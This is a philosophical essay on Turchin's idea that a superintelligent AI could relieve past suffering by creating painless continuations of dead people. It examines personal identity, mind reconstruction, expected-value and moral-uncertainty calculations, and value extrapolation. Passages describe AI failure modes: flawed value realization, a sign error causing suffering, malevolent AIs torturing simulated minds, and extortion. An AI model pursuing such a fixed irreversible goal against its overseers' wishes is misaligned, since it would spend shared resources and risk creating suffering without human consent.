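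Compensation does have the advantage of preserving the ordinary reasons to relieve pain. If Ann's doctor averaged over her continuations, the prospect of a thousand copies left him with almost no reason to treat her. If the AI will only compensate her, stopping her last nine seconds of agony is worth 90 to her whether or not she later gets a second life.

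## Whether the rescued copy is the person who suffered

A second life compensates Ann only if she herself lives it. The person-affecting case for Turchin's painless continuations also depends mostly on whether the continuations are Ann.

Suppose Ann died in pain three hundred years ago and nothing remains of her brain. An AI builds a new brain in the state hers would have reached a second later if the pain had begun to fade. The woman who wakes up says her name is Ann, remembers Ann's childhood, and asks why it has stopped hurting.

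### Being exactly alike and being the same person

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes *qualitative identity* (exact similarity) from *numerical identity* (being one and the same thing). Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are two balls. If someone paints one red, it looks different but is still the same ball. The woman who wakes up is as much like Ann as anyone could be, and the question is whether she is numerically the same person.

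Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. People disagree about whether the traveller survives as the replica or dies.

Ann's copy differs from the replica on Mars in two ways. The delay is three centuries instead of a few minutes, but this seems unimportant. Someone who trusted the machine would have no reason to trust it less if the signal took three hundred years to reach a more distant planet. It may matter more that nobody scanned Ann, so the AI has to get its information about her in some other way.

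### Four accounts of a late copy

On Turchin's account, a copy with the sufferer's memories is the person who suffered, however it got those memories. The idea that memory makes someone the same person goes back to John Locke, though Parfit thinks it is implausible on its own. One problem is that a man may sincerely seem to remember commanding the French at Waterloo without being Napoleon. The natural explanation for why he isn't Napoleon is that his memories don't come from anything Napoleon experienced. Turchin could say instead that they don't match Napoleon's closely enough, but he would then have to accept that a man whose delusions happened to match perfectly would be Napoleon.

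Many philosophers avoid this result by requiring *causal psychological continuity*, where the later person's memories and character must come from the earlier person's in the right way. A commenter on Pruss's *Argument against psychological identity* (2007) points out that psychological theories of identity typically require such a causal relation, and that one thing can be a copy of another without being caused by it. Ann's experiences would be among the causes of the copy's memories if the AI worked from a detailed record of her brain, but not if it produced the same brain by luck.

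A commenter on the forum post *Resurrection through simulation* says that someone can believe in mind uploading without believing that a coincidental duplicate would be the same person. Another replies that an uploaded mind is just a string of bits, with no tag to show its history. If someone shuffled an upload with an identical file made at random, nobody could tell which was which. But a forged banknote is still a forgery even if nobody could tell it from a real one.

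On the *physical criterion*, a person survives only if enough of her brain survives as the brain of a living person. Ann's brain is gone, so the copy is somebody else. Parfit mentions that some Christians insist on burial because they think if fire destroyed their bodies, even God could only create replicas of them. Others believe God could reassemble the original matter, as a watchmaker reassembles a watch.

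*Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity* argues that an AI would gain nothing by tracking down Ann's atoms, because the idea of the "same atom" has no role in modern physics. This is a good objection to reassembly but not to the physical criterion, which does not require the same atoms. In Parfit's example, a wooden ship that stays afloat while workers replace every plank over fifty years is still the same ship. Ann's copy lacks that kind of unbroken history.

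On the last account, a person is, or has, a soul. Huemer (2024) defends a view on which everyone exists at all times and only gains or loses a body. Ann would then still exist, and the copy would be Ann only if her soul entered it. Turchin (2018) suggests in *Digital Immortality* that a soul might "return" to a good enough replica, but the AI has no known way to make this happen or to check whether it has.

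| Account | Copy made from a full record of Ann's brain | Identical copy made by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and similarity | Ann | Ann |
| Causal psychological continuity | Ann, if an indirect cause is enough | not Ann |
| Continuity of the brain | not Ann | not Ann |
| Soul | Ann only if her soul is in it | Ann only if her soul is in it |

### Turchin's choice between a copy and a soul

Turchin claims that either a copy is the original or an immaterial soul exists. The copy contains all the information that was in Ann's mind, so if it isn't Ann, it must lack something other than information. He expects people who don't believe in souls to conclude that the copy is Ann. He thinks that if souls exist, God probably does too and could be benevolent, in which case God would probably prevent the worst suffering. But Ann did suffer, so if God exists, God evidently doesn't prevent all agony.

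The choice between information and a soul isn't exhaustive, because a continuous brain is neither. Turchin and Chernyakov themselves say in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* that the missing ingredient could be either a soul or "continuity of consciousness", and they give the example of candles that still preserve fire from the Hiroshima explosion. A flame passed from wick to wick since 1945 has a history that a flame from a new match lacks, even if the two burn exactly alike, and it doesn't need a soul to have that history.

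Turchin and Chernyakov object that nobody can measure this further ingredient, so people believe in it without evidence. That may be true of souls, but whether Ann's brain survived is an ordinary historical question. In an online discussion, Turchin adds that a causal link between moments is almost as big an assumption as a soul. This also seems wrong, because everyone already accepts that brains last and that experiences cause memories.

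Turchin would do better to say that continuity exists but isn't important. If the copy thinks and feels exactly as Ann would have, it is hard to see why Ann should care whether the same brain lasted throughout. But he would then have to give up his claim that only someone who believes in souls can deny that the copy is Ann.

### A thousand people with an equal claim

Suppose that memory and similarity are enough after all, and the AI makes 1,000 continuations of Ann's first second. They all remember it equally well. A lecture from the University of Notre Dame uses a traveller whom a machine sends to both Mars and Venus to show why this is a problem. In Ann's case, the argument goes as follows:

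1. If memory is enough, then the continuation in the blue room is Ann, and so is the continuation in the green room.
2. If each of them is Ann, they are the same person as each other.
3. But they are two people, since one can fall asleep while the other stays awake.
4. So memory isn't enough.

Parfit's statement of the physical criterion blocks the same argument with a clause that rules out branching, and a memory theorist could add a similar clause. A single continuation of Ann's tenth second would then be Ann, but if the AI made another, neither would be. Making a thousand copies would therefore prevent the rescue that one copy would have achieved. For each of her first nine seconds, even one copy would be a second continuation, because her own next second of agony is already the first. If AIs in other universes also copied her, her survival would depend on events that nobody in her universe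 could detect.

One could say instead that exactly one of the thousand is Ann, but as deRosset (2023) notes about cases of this kind, nothing makes it one of them rather than another. Or one could say that all of them are Ann. According to *Mind uploading does speed matter* (2015), Keith Wiley and Randal Koene take this view of uploading, holding that a single identity can split. "Ann" would then name something like a family tree, and two copies could both be Ann without being the same person.

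David Lewis's more careful proposal is that two people can share the part of their lives before a division, just as two roads can share a stretch before they part. Parfit explains that Lewis would count them as one person until they divide, although strictly there are two.

If the AI continues Ann's first second 1,000 times, then 1,001 people shared that second. One of them suffers for nine more seconds and dies, and the other thousand escape. On this view, the woman who dies is a different person from everyone who escapes, so the scheme doesn't help her unless the AI also continues her tenth second.

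### Whether relief needs identity

In Thornley's story, surgeons put half of Anna's brain into each of two bodies. Parfit used a similar case for a different purpose. He thought that the question of which resulting person he would be had no answer, and that this didn't matter. In *What Matters in Survival*, Uzquiano separates the claim that identity can be indeterminate from the claim that people should care about psychological continuity, which normally accompanies identity, rather than about identity itself.

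If Parfit is right, the AI has to show only that its copies have the relation to Ann that makes ordinary survival worth wanting, not that any of them is Ann. But his argument doesn't establish that copies made centuries later have this relation. As Parfit (1993) points out, each person in the division case still has enough of the original brain, which is the normal cause of psychological continuity. He believes any other cause would do, but says the division case neither requires nor supports this claim. The philosopher Peter Unger holds that what matters is the survival of enough of the brain to support minimal mental functioning. Someone who agrees with Unger can accept that identity isn't what matters in division and still deny that a copy made centuries later is any use to Ann.

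But even if any cause will do, it doesn't follow that the copies relieve her pain. In another of Parfit's cases, an improved scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart. He will die within days, while his replica on Mars will live for another forty years, look after his children and finish his book. Parfit argues that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, so the traveller's prospect is much less bad than it seems.

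This is plausible as a claim about what the traveller would lose by dying, because the replica can live the years and finish the projects that the traveller can't. But suppose the heart failure will be agonizing. Parfit observes that the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. Likewise, the traveller's chest still hurts when the replica relaxes, so he would be foolish to refuse morphine because the replica is comfortable.

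Ann is in the traveller's position after her first second of agony. The woman who goes on suffering continues her at least as well as any copy does, since she has the same memories and also the same brain. If psychological continuity is what matters, Ann has it with both the woman who goes on suffering and the women who recover. One commenter on *Resurrection through simulation* imagines leaving a copying machine both to die of cancer and to live in a digital utopia. He says both people would be him and he would care about both. Someone with that attitude can be glad about the utopia but still has reason to worry about the cancer.

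### If there is no deep fact about who someone is

Turchin's scheme also makes it harder to explain why it should matter whom the AI helps. On his view, nothing deeper than memory connects Ann to herself even one second later, which is why a copy can be Ann. But person-affecting views favour Ann over a happy stranger because they treat the boundary between two people as important. Parfit thought that if identity involves no deep fact, these boundaries are less important, and that this supports an impersonal morality, in which what matters is how much suffering there is rather than whose it is. He even suggested treating the rough divisions within a life as somewhat like the divisions between lives.

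*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises a similar problem for people who hope to survive as radically altered beings. They must either adopt a loose view of identity and explain why such survival is worth wanting, or keep the ordinary view and explain how it is possible. The paper argues that the main replies to Parfit are either defective or incompatible with transhumanism. Turchin faces the same choice. On the ordinary view the copy isn't Ann, and on the loose view it is less clear why the AI should prefer Ann to a stranger.

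Under two extreme theories that Turchin mentions, an AI has no reason to give its new minds Ann's memories. According to *open individualism*, everybody is the same person, so a happy stranger is as much Ann as her copy is. According to *empty individualism*, nobody lasts longer than a moment, so even the next second in Ann's own body isn't hers. Turchin needs a theory between these extremes, on which memory makes a mind Ann's and it still matters whether a mind is hers.

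A defender of person-affecting views can reply that concern for particular people doesn't depend on a deep fact about identity. A mother comforts her son because he is her son, and she would have no less reason to do so if a philosopher persuaded her that his identity consists only of memories, habits and a body that hold together over time. A commenter under *Resurrection through simulation* was troubled by the idea that there is no self beyond the present moment, but came to accept it, concluding that he extends through time as he does through space and doesn't have to be a fundamental part of nature to count as a self.

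This reply works for the mother, but she cares about a child who has the same body, history and place in her life. Ann's copy has some of these things and lacks others. Another commenter thinks that people judge identity by weighing many such features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. If identity involves nothing more, concern for Ann could reasonably extend to her copy, but someone who didn't extend it would not be overlooking any fact.

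The reply also makes concern a matter of degree, because memories and character change. Suppose that a copy's connection to Ann's last moment halves every ten years, and that each good year counts for Ann in proportion to the connection that remains. A thousand good years would then count for only

$$\int_0^{1000} 2^{-t/10}\,dt \approx 14.4$$

years. The AI would have a strong reason to give Ann's copy a good first decade, but by the third century it would be looking after somebody who was almost a stranger to her.

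### Rebuilding a mind from what it left behind

If a copy with the right memories would be Ann, the AI still has to find out what she remembered. Turchin estimates that fully describing a brain's connections takes about $10^{16}$ bytes, while recording everything a person says and does in seventy years takes about $2 \times 10^{12}$, or 5,000 times less. Even a complete film of Ann's life would therefore contain too little information to determine how her brain was wired.

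Turchin thinks the AI could copy a person without knowing the brain's wiring, since people lose neurons throughout their lives and remain themselves. He estimates that the conscious memory worth recovering is about a gigabyte, and that most of what is distinctive and important in it might fit into 10 megabytes, about five times the length of *War and Peace*.

In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin describes several ways to use what survives. The AI could adjust its general model of the human mind until the model behaved as Ann did, though he expects the result to be rough, like a very advanced chatbot. It could also study her letters in the order she wrote them to predict what she would have written next. DNA might survive in graves, old furniture or even soil. *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge* estimates that a person's genes contain 1.5 megabytes of information and suggests that,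 for people in the distant past, an AI could infer the genes and then try out many possible lives. But genes alone can't determine who somebody was, since identical twins share them.

A sceptic in an online discussion compares the task to guessing the order of a pack of cards. There are about $8 \times 10^{67}$ ways to arrange 52 cards, and a brain has more than 80 billion neurons. The sceptic concludes that no AI could generate enough versions of a person to produce the right one, or recognise it if it did.

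The size of these numbers isn't the whole problem. Anyone who has seen the pack can write its order on a scrap of paper, because 226 bits are enough to pick out one arrangement. Guessing becomes hopeless when information is missing, since every missing bit doubles the number of candidates. If the AI knew 99% of Ann's 10 megabytes, the other 800,000 bits would leave

$$2^{800{,}000} \approx 10^{240{,}000}$$

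possibilities, and nothing in its evidence would favour one of them over another.

The usual answer is that the AI doesn't need an exact match. By Turchin's strict standard, the copy is the same person if it differs from the original no more than she would after a night's sleep, which he guesses is a loss of about 0.1% of her personal data. By his mild standard, the copy may differ as much as she would if she forgot the last year, which he thinks could mean losing more than half of her memories. A copy without the missing 1% fails the strict standard but easily meets the mild one, so the AI could leave that part blank and wouldn't have to search.

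This is a good answer for somebody who left diaries, photographs and hours of video. With less evidence, a generous standard can let one copy match two people, which is the reverse of branching. Suppose identical twins grew up in the same house, and the AI's rough copy is equally close to both. By the generous standard, the copy could be either twin, but it can't be both, since they were two people.

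Missing memories pose a more specific problem for relieving past pain. Turchin expects that records will usually omit a person's last days and that she will return with something like amnesia about them. This needn't stop her from being the same person, because people often lose such memories after a serious illness. But a copy has to remember a moment in order to continue from it. If the woman in the fire had left letters, they might have described her childhood, but not her last ten minutes. A copy based on them would wake up as the woman she was some months earlier. This could give her a second life, but the copy wouldn't continue from the moments when she was burning. The AI could add a memory of burning, based on what it knows about burns in general, but it would have no evidence that the memory matched hers.

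### Minds made at random

The woman left no letters, so Turchin's AI would have to generate most of her mind at random. If it covered every possibility, one of the minds would match her exactly, down to her last second. The AI would have made the same mind if she had died peacefully, or if she had never lived. A novelist who invents a character has not written a real woman's biography, even if the novelist later learns that she had exactly that life.

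If memory and similarity are enough for identity, the matching mind is the woman who burned, even without a causal connection to her. If identity requires that connection, random generation rescues nobody. Cooperation between universes doesn't solve the problem, because the AI producing her mind would never have had any contact with her world. A bone from the ashes would provide a causal connection, but it would carry only her genes, and a random number generator would still have to supply the memories that made the life hers.

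The AI also couldn't tell any of these minds who she was. Suppose one of them wakes up in the cool room, remembers the fire and asks whether her children got out. The AI wouldn't know whether she had any children. If everything possible exists, her memories fit some universes in which they escaped and others in which they didn't.

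## What a friendly AI should do while these questions are open

Nobody has settled whether the person who wakes up in the cool room would be the woman who burned, but anyone who builds a friendly AI still has to give it goals. Turchin recommends including the relief of past suffering among the possible goals of a *singleton*, a single agency that governs the whole world, in this case an AI whose rule is irreversible. He also says that nobody should make an AI carry out his method until the AI is superintelligent, has proved benevolent, and can decide for itself whether the method is good.

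### A goal without a method

The recommendations seem compatible, because relief is the goal and copying is only one possible way to achieve it. A hospital can commit to relieving pain before it knows which drugs work. Turchin likewise says in *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* that he wouldn't advocate exactly this method, but he thinks it is important to know that we are not helpless.

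A hospital that finds no effective drug can accept that it has failed. An AI whose fixed goal was to cure past suffering might instead look for whatever came closest to meeting that goal, and making copies is the obvious candidate. It could then make copies even if it had good reason to think that they do nothing for the dead.

People would also struggle to agree on when the AI had proved benevolent. If it announced a plan to run a thousand Anns, Turchin might see this as evidence of kindness, while his critics would see it as evidence that its values had gone wrong.

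A conditional goal would avoid the first problem and reduce the second. The AI could aim to benefit past people if anything it can do would be good for them. It could then conclude that nothing would, and leave them alone.

### What the rescue would displace

Turchin estimates that defeating the malevolent AIs would take almost all the resources of the observable universe, and that the benevolent AIs might lose anyway. Those resources would then be unavailable for projects that nobody can imagine yet, and the happier new people and alien civilisations might never exist.

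An AI that filled the galaxies with new, happy people would crowd out aliens just as much as one that used those galaxies to relieve past suffering. The loss to aliens is therefore a reason to leave some of the universe alone, whatever the AI does with the rest.

Someone may later think of a better project, which is a reason not to start the rescues too soon. An AI that works on something else for a million years can still turn to the dead afterwards with whatever resources remain, but if it uses up the available energy on rescues, it can't go back and try the better idea.

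### Errors that add suffering

Turchin also warns that a mistake could cause the kind of suffering he hopes to cure. His example is an AI that seems benevolent but fills the universe with pictures of smiling faces instead of happy people. That would be a waste, but nobody would be in pain. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss a worse possibility called *flawed realization*, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but a flaw drastically changes the result. They think such an AI could produce much more suffering than one with goals completely unlike ours.

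The rescue seems especially vulnerable to this. Turchin describes how a malevolent AI could torture every possible mind, using a machine that generates random files, checks which of them describe minds, and works out what each mind would find most unpleasant. He points out that a benevolent AI could use almost the same machine. The main difference would be what each AI did with the minds it found.

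Sotala and Gloor discuss a proposal by Yudkowsky to keep AI designs far away from designs that would cause suffering. If an AI is built to maximize everything humans value, using a complete description of those values, a single sign error could make it minimize those things instead. An AI without that description can't make that mistake. By the same reasoning, giving an AI precise descriptions of minds in agony is dangerous, even with instructions to end the agony.

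Even a small chance of failure can give the rescue a negative expected value. Suppose a continuation of Ann is worth +50 if the relief works, but if it fails, she stays in agony at −10 a second until somebody notices. The table shows the failure rate at which the expected value falls to zero.

| Time before somebody notices | Value of a failed continuation | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
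| One hour | −36,000 | about 1 in 720 |
| One day | −864,000 | about 1 in 17,000 |
| One year | about −315 million | about 1 in 6.3 million |

An AI that creates happy strangers could also make mistakes, but it doesn't have to begin with a mind that remembers burning.

Some suffering might occur even if the AI makes no mistake. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her settings are averages of many brains, and her thinking is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, and it takes about another million years before she can think clearly. A superintelligence would presumably be more efficient, but if it had to rebuild Ann from incomplete records by trial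 and error, it might create many confused and frightened minds before one that resembled her.

A goal of relieving suffering can also attract extortion. Sotala and Gloor note that other superintelligences could create suffering to coerce an AI that aims to reduce it. Nobody can make past suffering worse than it was, so a goal limited to people who died before the AI existed would leave an extortionist little to threaten. Turchin's goal is less safe from extortion because it also includes rescuing the future victims of malevolent AIs.

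The remaining danger Turchin mentions is that the AI might have the wrong theory of personal identity. He replies that such an AI would cause many other problems, for example when it uploaded living people to computers. He is right, and those problems would be more serious. An AI that wrongly believes an upload is the same person may kill living people by uploading them, whereas the same mistake about Ann leaves her no worse off and wastes resources the AI could have used for something else.

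### A small decision

Suppose an AI has enough resources either to create the best new life it can or to create a painless continuation of a past sufferer. Let $L$ be the value it loses by not creating the best new life. Let $p$ be its credence that the continuation benefits the past sufferer, and let $B$ be the extra value if it does. The loss is certain and the benefit is not, so relief is better when

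$$pB > L.$$

Here are two hypothetical cases. In case A, a full record of Ann's brain survives. In case B, the AI has to guess what the woman in the fire was like, using computing power that could instead have extended a stranger's life.

| | Case A: Ann, with a full record | Case B: the woman in the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the continuation's own life | +50 | +50 |
| Best new life for the same resources | +60 | +80 |
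| $L$ | 10 | 30 |
| $B$ | 40 | 40 |
| Relief is better if $p$ is above | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Turchin puts the chance that his method works at 10 to 50 per cent. In case A, the rescue fails the test at 10 per cent and passes it at 50, so this range doesn't settle case A, but it does rule out case B.

The credence is also likely to be lower in case B, because several things have to be true for the continuation to benefit anyone. Say the AI gives a 40% chance that an accurate copy would be the same person, and an 80% chance that later good counts in favour of someone who has already suffered. If the copy of Ann has a 90% chance of being accurate enough, then

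$$p = 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.29,$$

which is just enough. If the copy of the woman in the fire has only a 10% chance, $p$ is about 0.03. These figures would favour people who left good records over those who left none, which seems unfair to the woman but follows from the AI's ignorance about her.

Making more copies doesn't necessarily improve the case. With 1,000 continuations of Ann, $L$ rises to 10,000. If each benefits her by the same amount, $B$ rises to 40,000 and the threshold stays at 0.25. If only the first benefits her, $B$ is still 40, and no credence could be high enough.

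In the first version of Turchin's proposal, the AI also copies the painful second. The copy feels that pain whether or not she is Ann, so its disvalue $S$ is certain, and the condition becomes

$$pB > L + S.$$

With $S = 10$, the threshold in case A doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. In case B it rises to 1, so relief could not be better even if the AI were certain that the copy would benefit the woman. If painful moments count tenfold, $S$ is 100 and the threshold in case A is 2.75, which is higher than any probability can be.

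The revised version offers the same benefit without the added pain, so an AI would have reason to prefer the first version only if it believed that copying the painful second raised the chance of helping Ann by more than 25 percentage points. Only then would the extra chance of a benefit of 40 outweigh the added pain of 10.

### Comparing values across moral views

The calculation treats $B$ and $L$ as amounts of the same thing. This is reasonable if the AI has settled on a moral view and is unsure only whether the copy is Ann. But the AI may also be unsure which moral view is right. On the total view, it doesn't matter whether a past person benefits, so $B$ is zero. On the view that only necessary people count, the stranger's happiness doesn't matter, so the AI loses nothing by not creating her.

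Suppose the AI is certain that the continuation in case A would be Ann. It has 0.3 credence in the necessary-people view, on which the rescue is better by 50, and 0.7 credence in the total view, on which the stranger is better by 10. Weighting each difference by its credence gives 15 for the rescue and 7 for the stranger, so the AI should rescue Ann.

But changing a moral view's units doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. If we multiply every number on the total view by three, that view still recommends the same acts, but an AI that adds up the values from both views should now create the stranger, by 21 to 15. To add these values, the AI needs to know how to convert one view's units into the other's, and neither view specifies this.

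One way to set the rate is to use a case where the views agree. On both views, it is good to improve the life of Ben, the living man in chronic pain, by 50 units. If this improvement has the same value on both, the original figures stand and the AI should favor Ann. Another way is to assume that the choice is equally important on each view. The AI should then follow the more probable view, which favors the stranger by 0.7 to 0.3. Both methods seem fair, but they give opposite answers.

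On some views, no amount of happiness can offset extreme suffering. An AI that gave such a view even a tiny credence might follow it in every choice that carried a risk of agony. It would then refuse to create Ann's continuation, and most strangers too.

### A limit on resources

An AI could avoid exchange rates by dividing its resources instead of adding up values. If it has a credence of 0.3 in a view that favours rescue, it could spend 30% of its resources on rescues and the rest on other things. This justifies Turchin's suggested limit better than the total view does.

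Limiting the number of rescues per person makes most sense if the first rescue matters more than later ones. If what matters is how well a person's life can go along a single branch, one good continuation achieves most of what is possible. Giving ten billion people one continuation each would require ten billion continuations, compared with the $10^{15}$ simulations in Turchin's estimate for diluting their pain, though the AI would still have to know who they were.

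Limits fit less well with Turchin's war against malevolent AIs. He says winning would take nearly everything, but he also assumes that benevolent AIs have a million times the resources of malevolent ones. If that is true, the benevolent AIs could use 1% of their resources and still have an advantage of ten thousand to one. If they need nearly everything, the advantage must be much smaller than he assumes.

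Under his original post, Turchin offers the alternative of letting chance decide which AIs take part. If there were many AIs and a tenth of them used all their resources on rescue, the total would be about the same as if every AI used a tenth of its resources. But if only one universe has a friendly AI, the random method has a 10% chance of using up everything and a 90% chance of helping nobody. A fixed limit is safer for an AI that doesn't know whether it has partners.

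### Leaving the question to human wishes

The AI's designers could avoid choosing a moral view by telling it to work out what people would want. Yudkowsky (2004) proposes this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a starting point for a friendly AI. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. For humanity as a whole, the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed.

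The wishes that count are those of living people. Yudkowsky refers to "those billions now in existence" and to humanity's billions "as they exist today". One question at the end of his paper is whether the AI would use "current and historical humans" as its data. He answers that he has in mind a detailed model of each mind, but doesn't say whether this includes the minds of people who have died.

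Later descriptions of the idea don't include the dead either. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* refers to what "currently existing humans" would want, and recommends the approach only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal. If Anyone Builds It's *Aligned to whom?*, a page on a book's companion website, recommends "all living humans" as an obvious default that people who disagree could settle on, but doesn't claim that it is ideal. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, wants to include present and future sentient non-humans, but not past ones such as the dinosaurs.

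The dead could still benefit, because the living might want the AI to help them. Yudkowsky takes a similar approach to chimpanzees, which have no say at the start but can be included in the next round if the extrapolated majority decides to include them. He also argues that infants are better off under the wishes of humanity as a whole, because a six-month-old has no wish to grow into an adult human. The woman in the fire would likewise depend on other people's concern for her.

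An AI would have good reasons not to give the dead a say of their own. The dead outnumber the living by about twelve to one, so they could outvote the living on everything. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI might give too much weight to historical values, and mention that people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. Extrapolation might correct such opinions, but an AI can't extrapolate the wishes of someone it knows nothing about. If it modelled the woman in enough detail to learn what she wanted, it might create the mind it was still deciding whether to create.

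To avoid this risk, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could be forbidden to run conscious simulations, and that it might still predict what large populations want even if it couldn't predict individuals. This may be enough here, since the AI doesn't need a model of the woman to know that she wanted the pain to stop. But he worries that the restriction could bias the AI's answers to questions such as which simulations are conscious, and its view of copies would depend partly on that answer.

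An AI could treat the dead as possible beneficiaries without giving them a vote. Whether it would do so depends on how far the living would agree. Knowing more would settle whether the AI can recover Ann's memories. But if there is no deep fact about whether a copy of Ann is Ann, two people could know everything and still disagree about whether to make one.

Yudkowsky thinks the AI should be cautious about approving plans and quick to heed objections, so it would need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep humanity out of one. A future in which most matter goes to rescuing the dead is very narrow, so a determined minority could probably prevent it. A modest rescue would have a better chance. When the predictions are too chaotic, a young AI should refer the problem back to its programmers or shut down instead of guessing.

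This approach conflicts with Turchin's wish to make relieving past suffering a goal of an AI with irreversible power. Yudkowsky thinks a starting design should avoid irreversible steps, and he distrusts moral principles that programmers write in by hand. If he is right, the designers shouldn't give the AI this goal, but they also shouldn't prevent the AI from adopting it.

### Whether the dead can wait

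Bradley and Saad argue for a strong presumption against creating and aligning artificial minds that have moral interests, and want to delay such systems until people have resolved the ethical problems. They mainly worry that developers would wrong emulations like Emma to make them safe and useful, for example by confining them and changing their goals. A rescued Ann wouldn't have to work for anyone, so she could be spared some of these wrongs. But the AI would still be creating a vulnerable mind and altering its memories. Waiting also wouldn't harm Ann, because she feels nothing while she is dead, and relief in a thousand years would be as good for her as relief tomorrow.

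People alive now can't wait that long. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His models, which are built from a person-affecting standpoint, suggest that accepting even a high probability of catastrophe is often worthwhile. But he considers only existing people, and sets aside simulation hypotheses and other "arcane considerations".

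Including the dead can reverse this conclusion. Suppose launching a superintelligence now has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Waiting twenty years would reduce this to 10%, but 15% of the people now alive would die in the meantime. If everyone alive at a successful launch gains one unit of welfare, the expected gain per person now alive is 0.8 for launching now and $0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.765$ for waiting, so launching now is better.

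Now add twelve dead people for each living one. Let $r$ be the chance that, after a successful launch, the AI can benefit a dead person by one unit. People who die during the delay join the dead, so waiting is better when

$$0.9\,(0.85 + 12.15r) > 0.8\,(1 + 12r),$$

which is true if $r$ is above about 2.6%. The dead lose nothing by waiting, but a catastrophe would take away their only chance.

Relying on this result would be rash. So many people have died that even a doubtful theory of identity can determine the result, and if the theory is false, a seventh of the people now alive will have died during a wait that achieved nothing. The calculation also assumes that the AI would try to help everyone who ever lived and that each of them would gain as much as a living person.

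The one drawback of waiting, for the dead, is that evidence about them decays. An AI that was still unsure could scan surviving letters, photographs and DNA very cheaply, without creating any minds. This would not help the woman in the fire, because no record of her survives.
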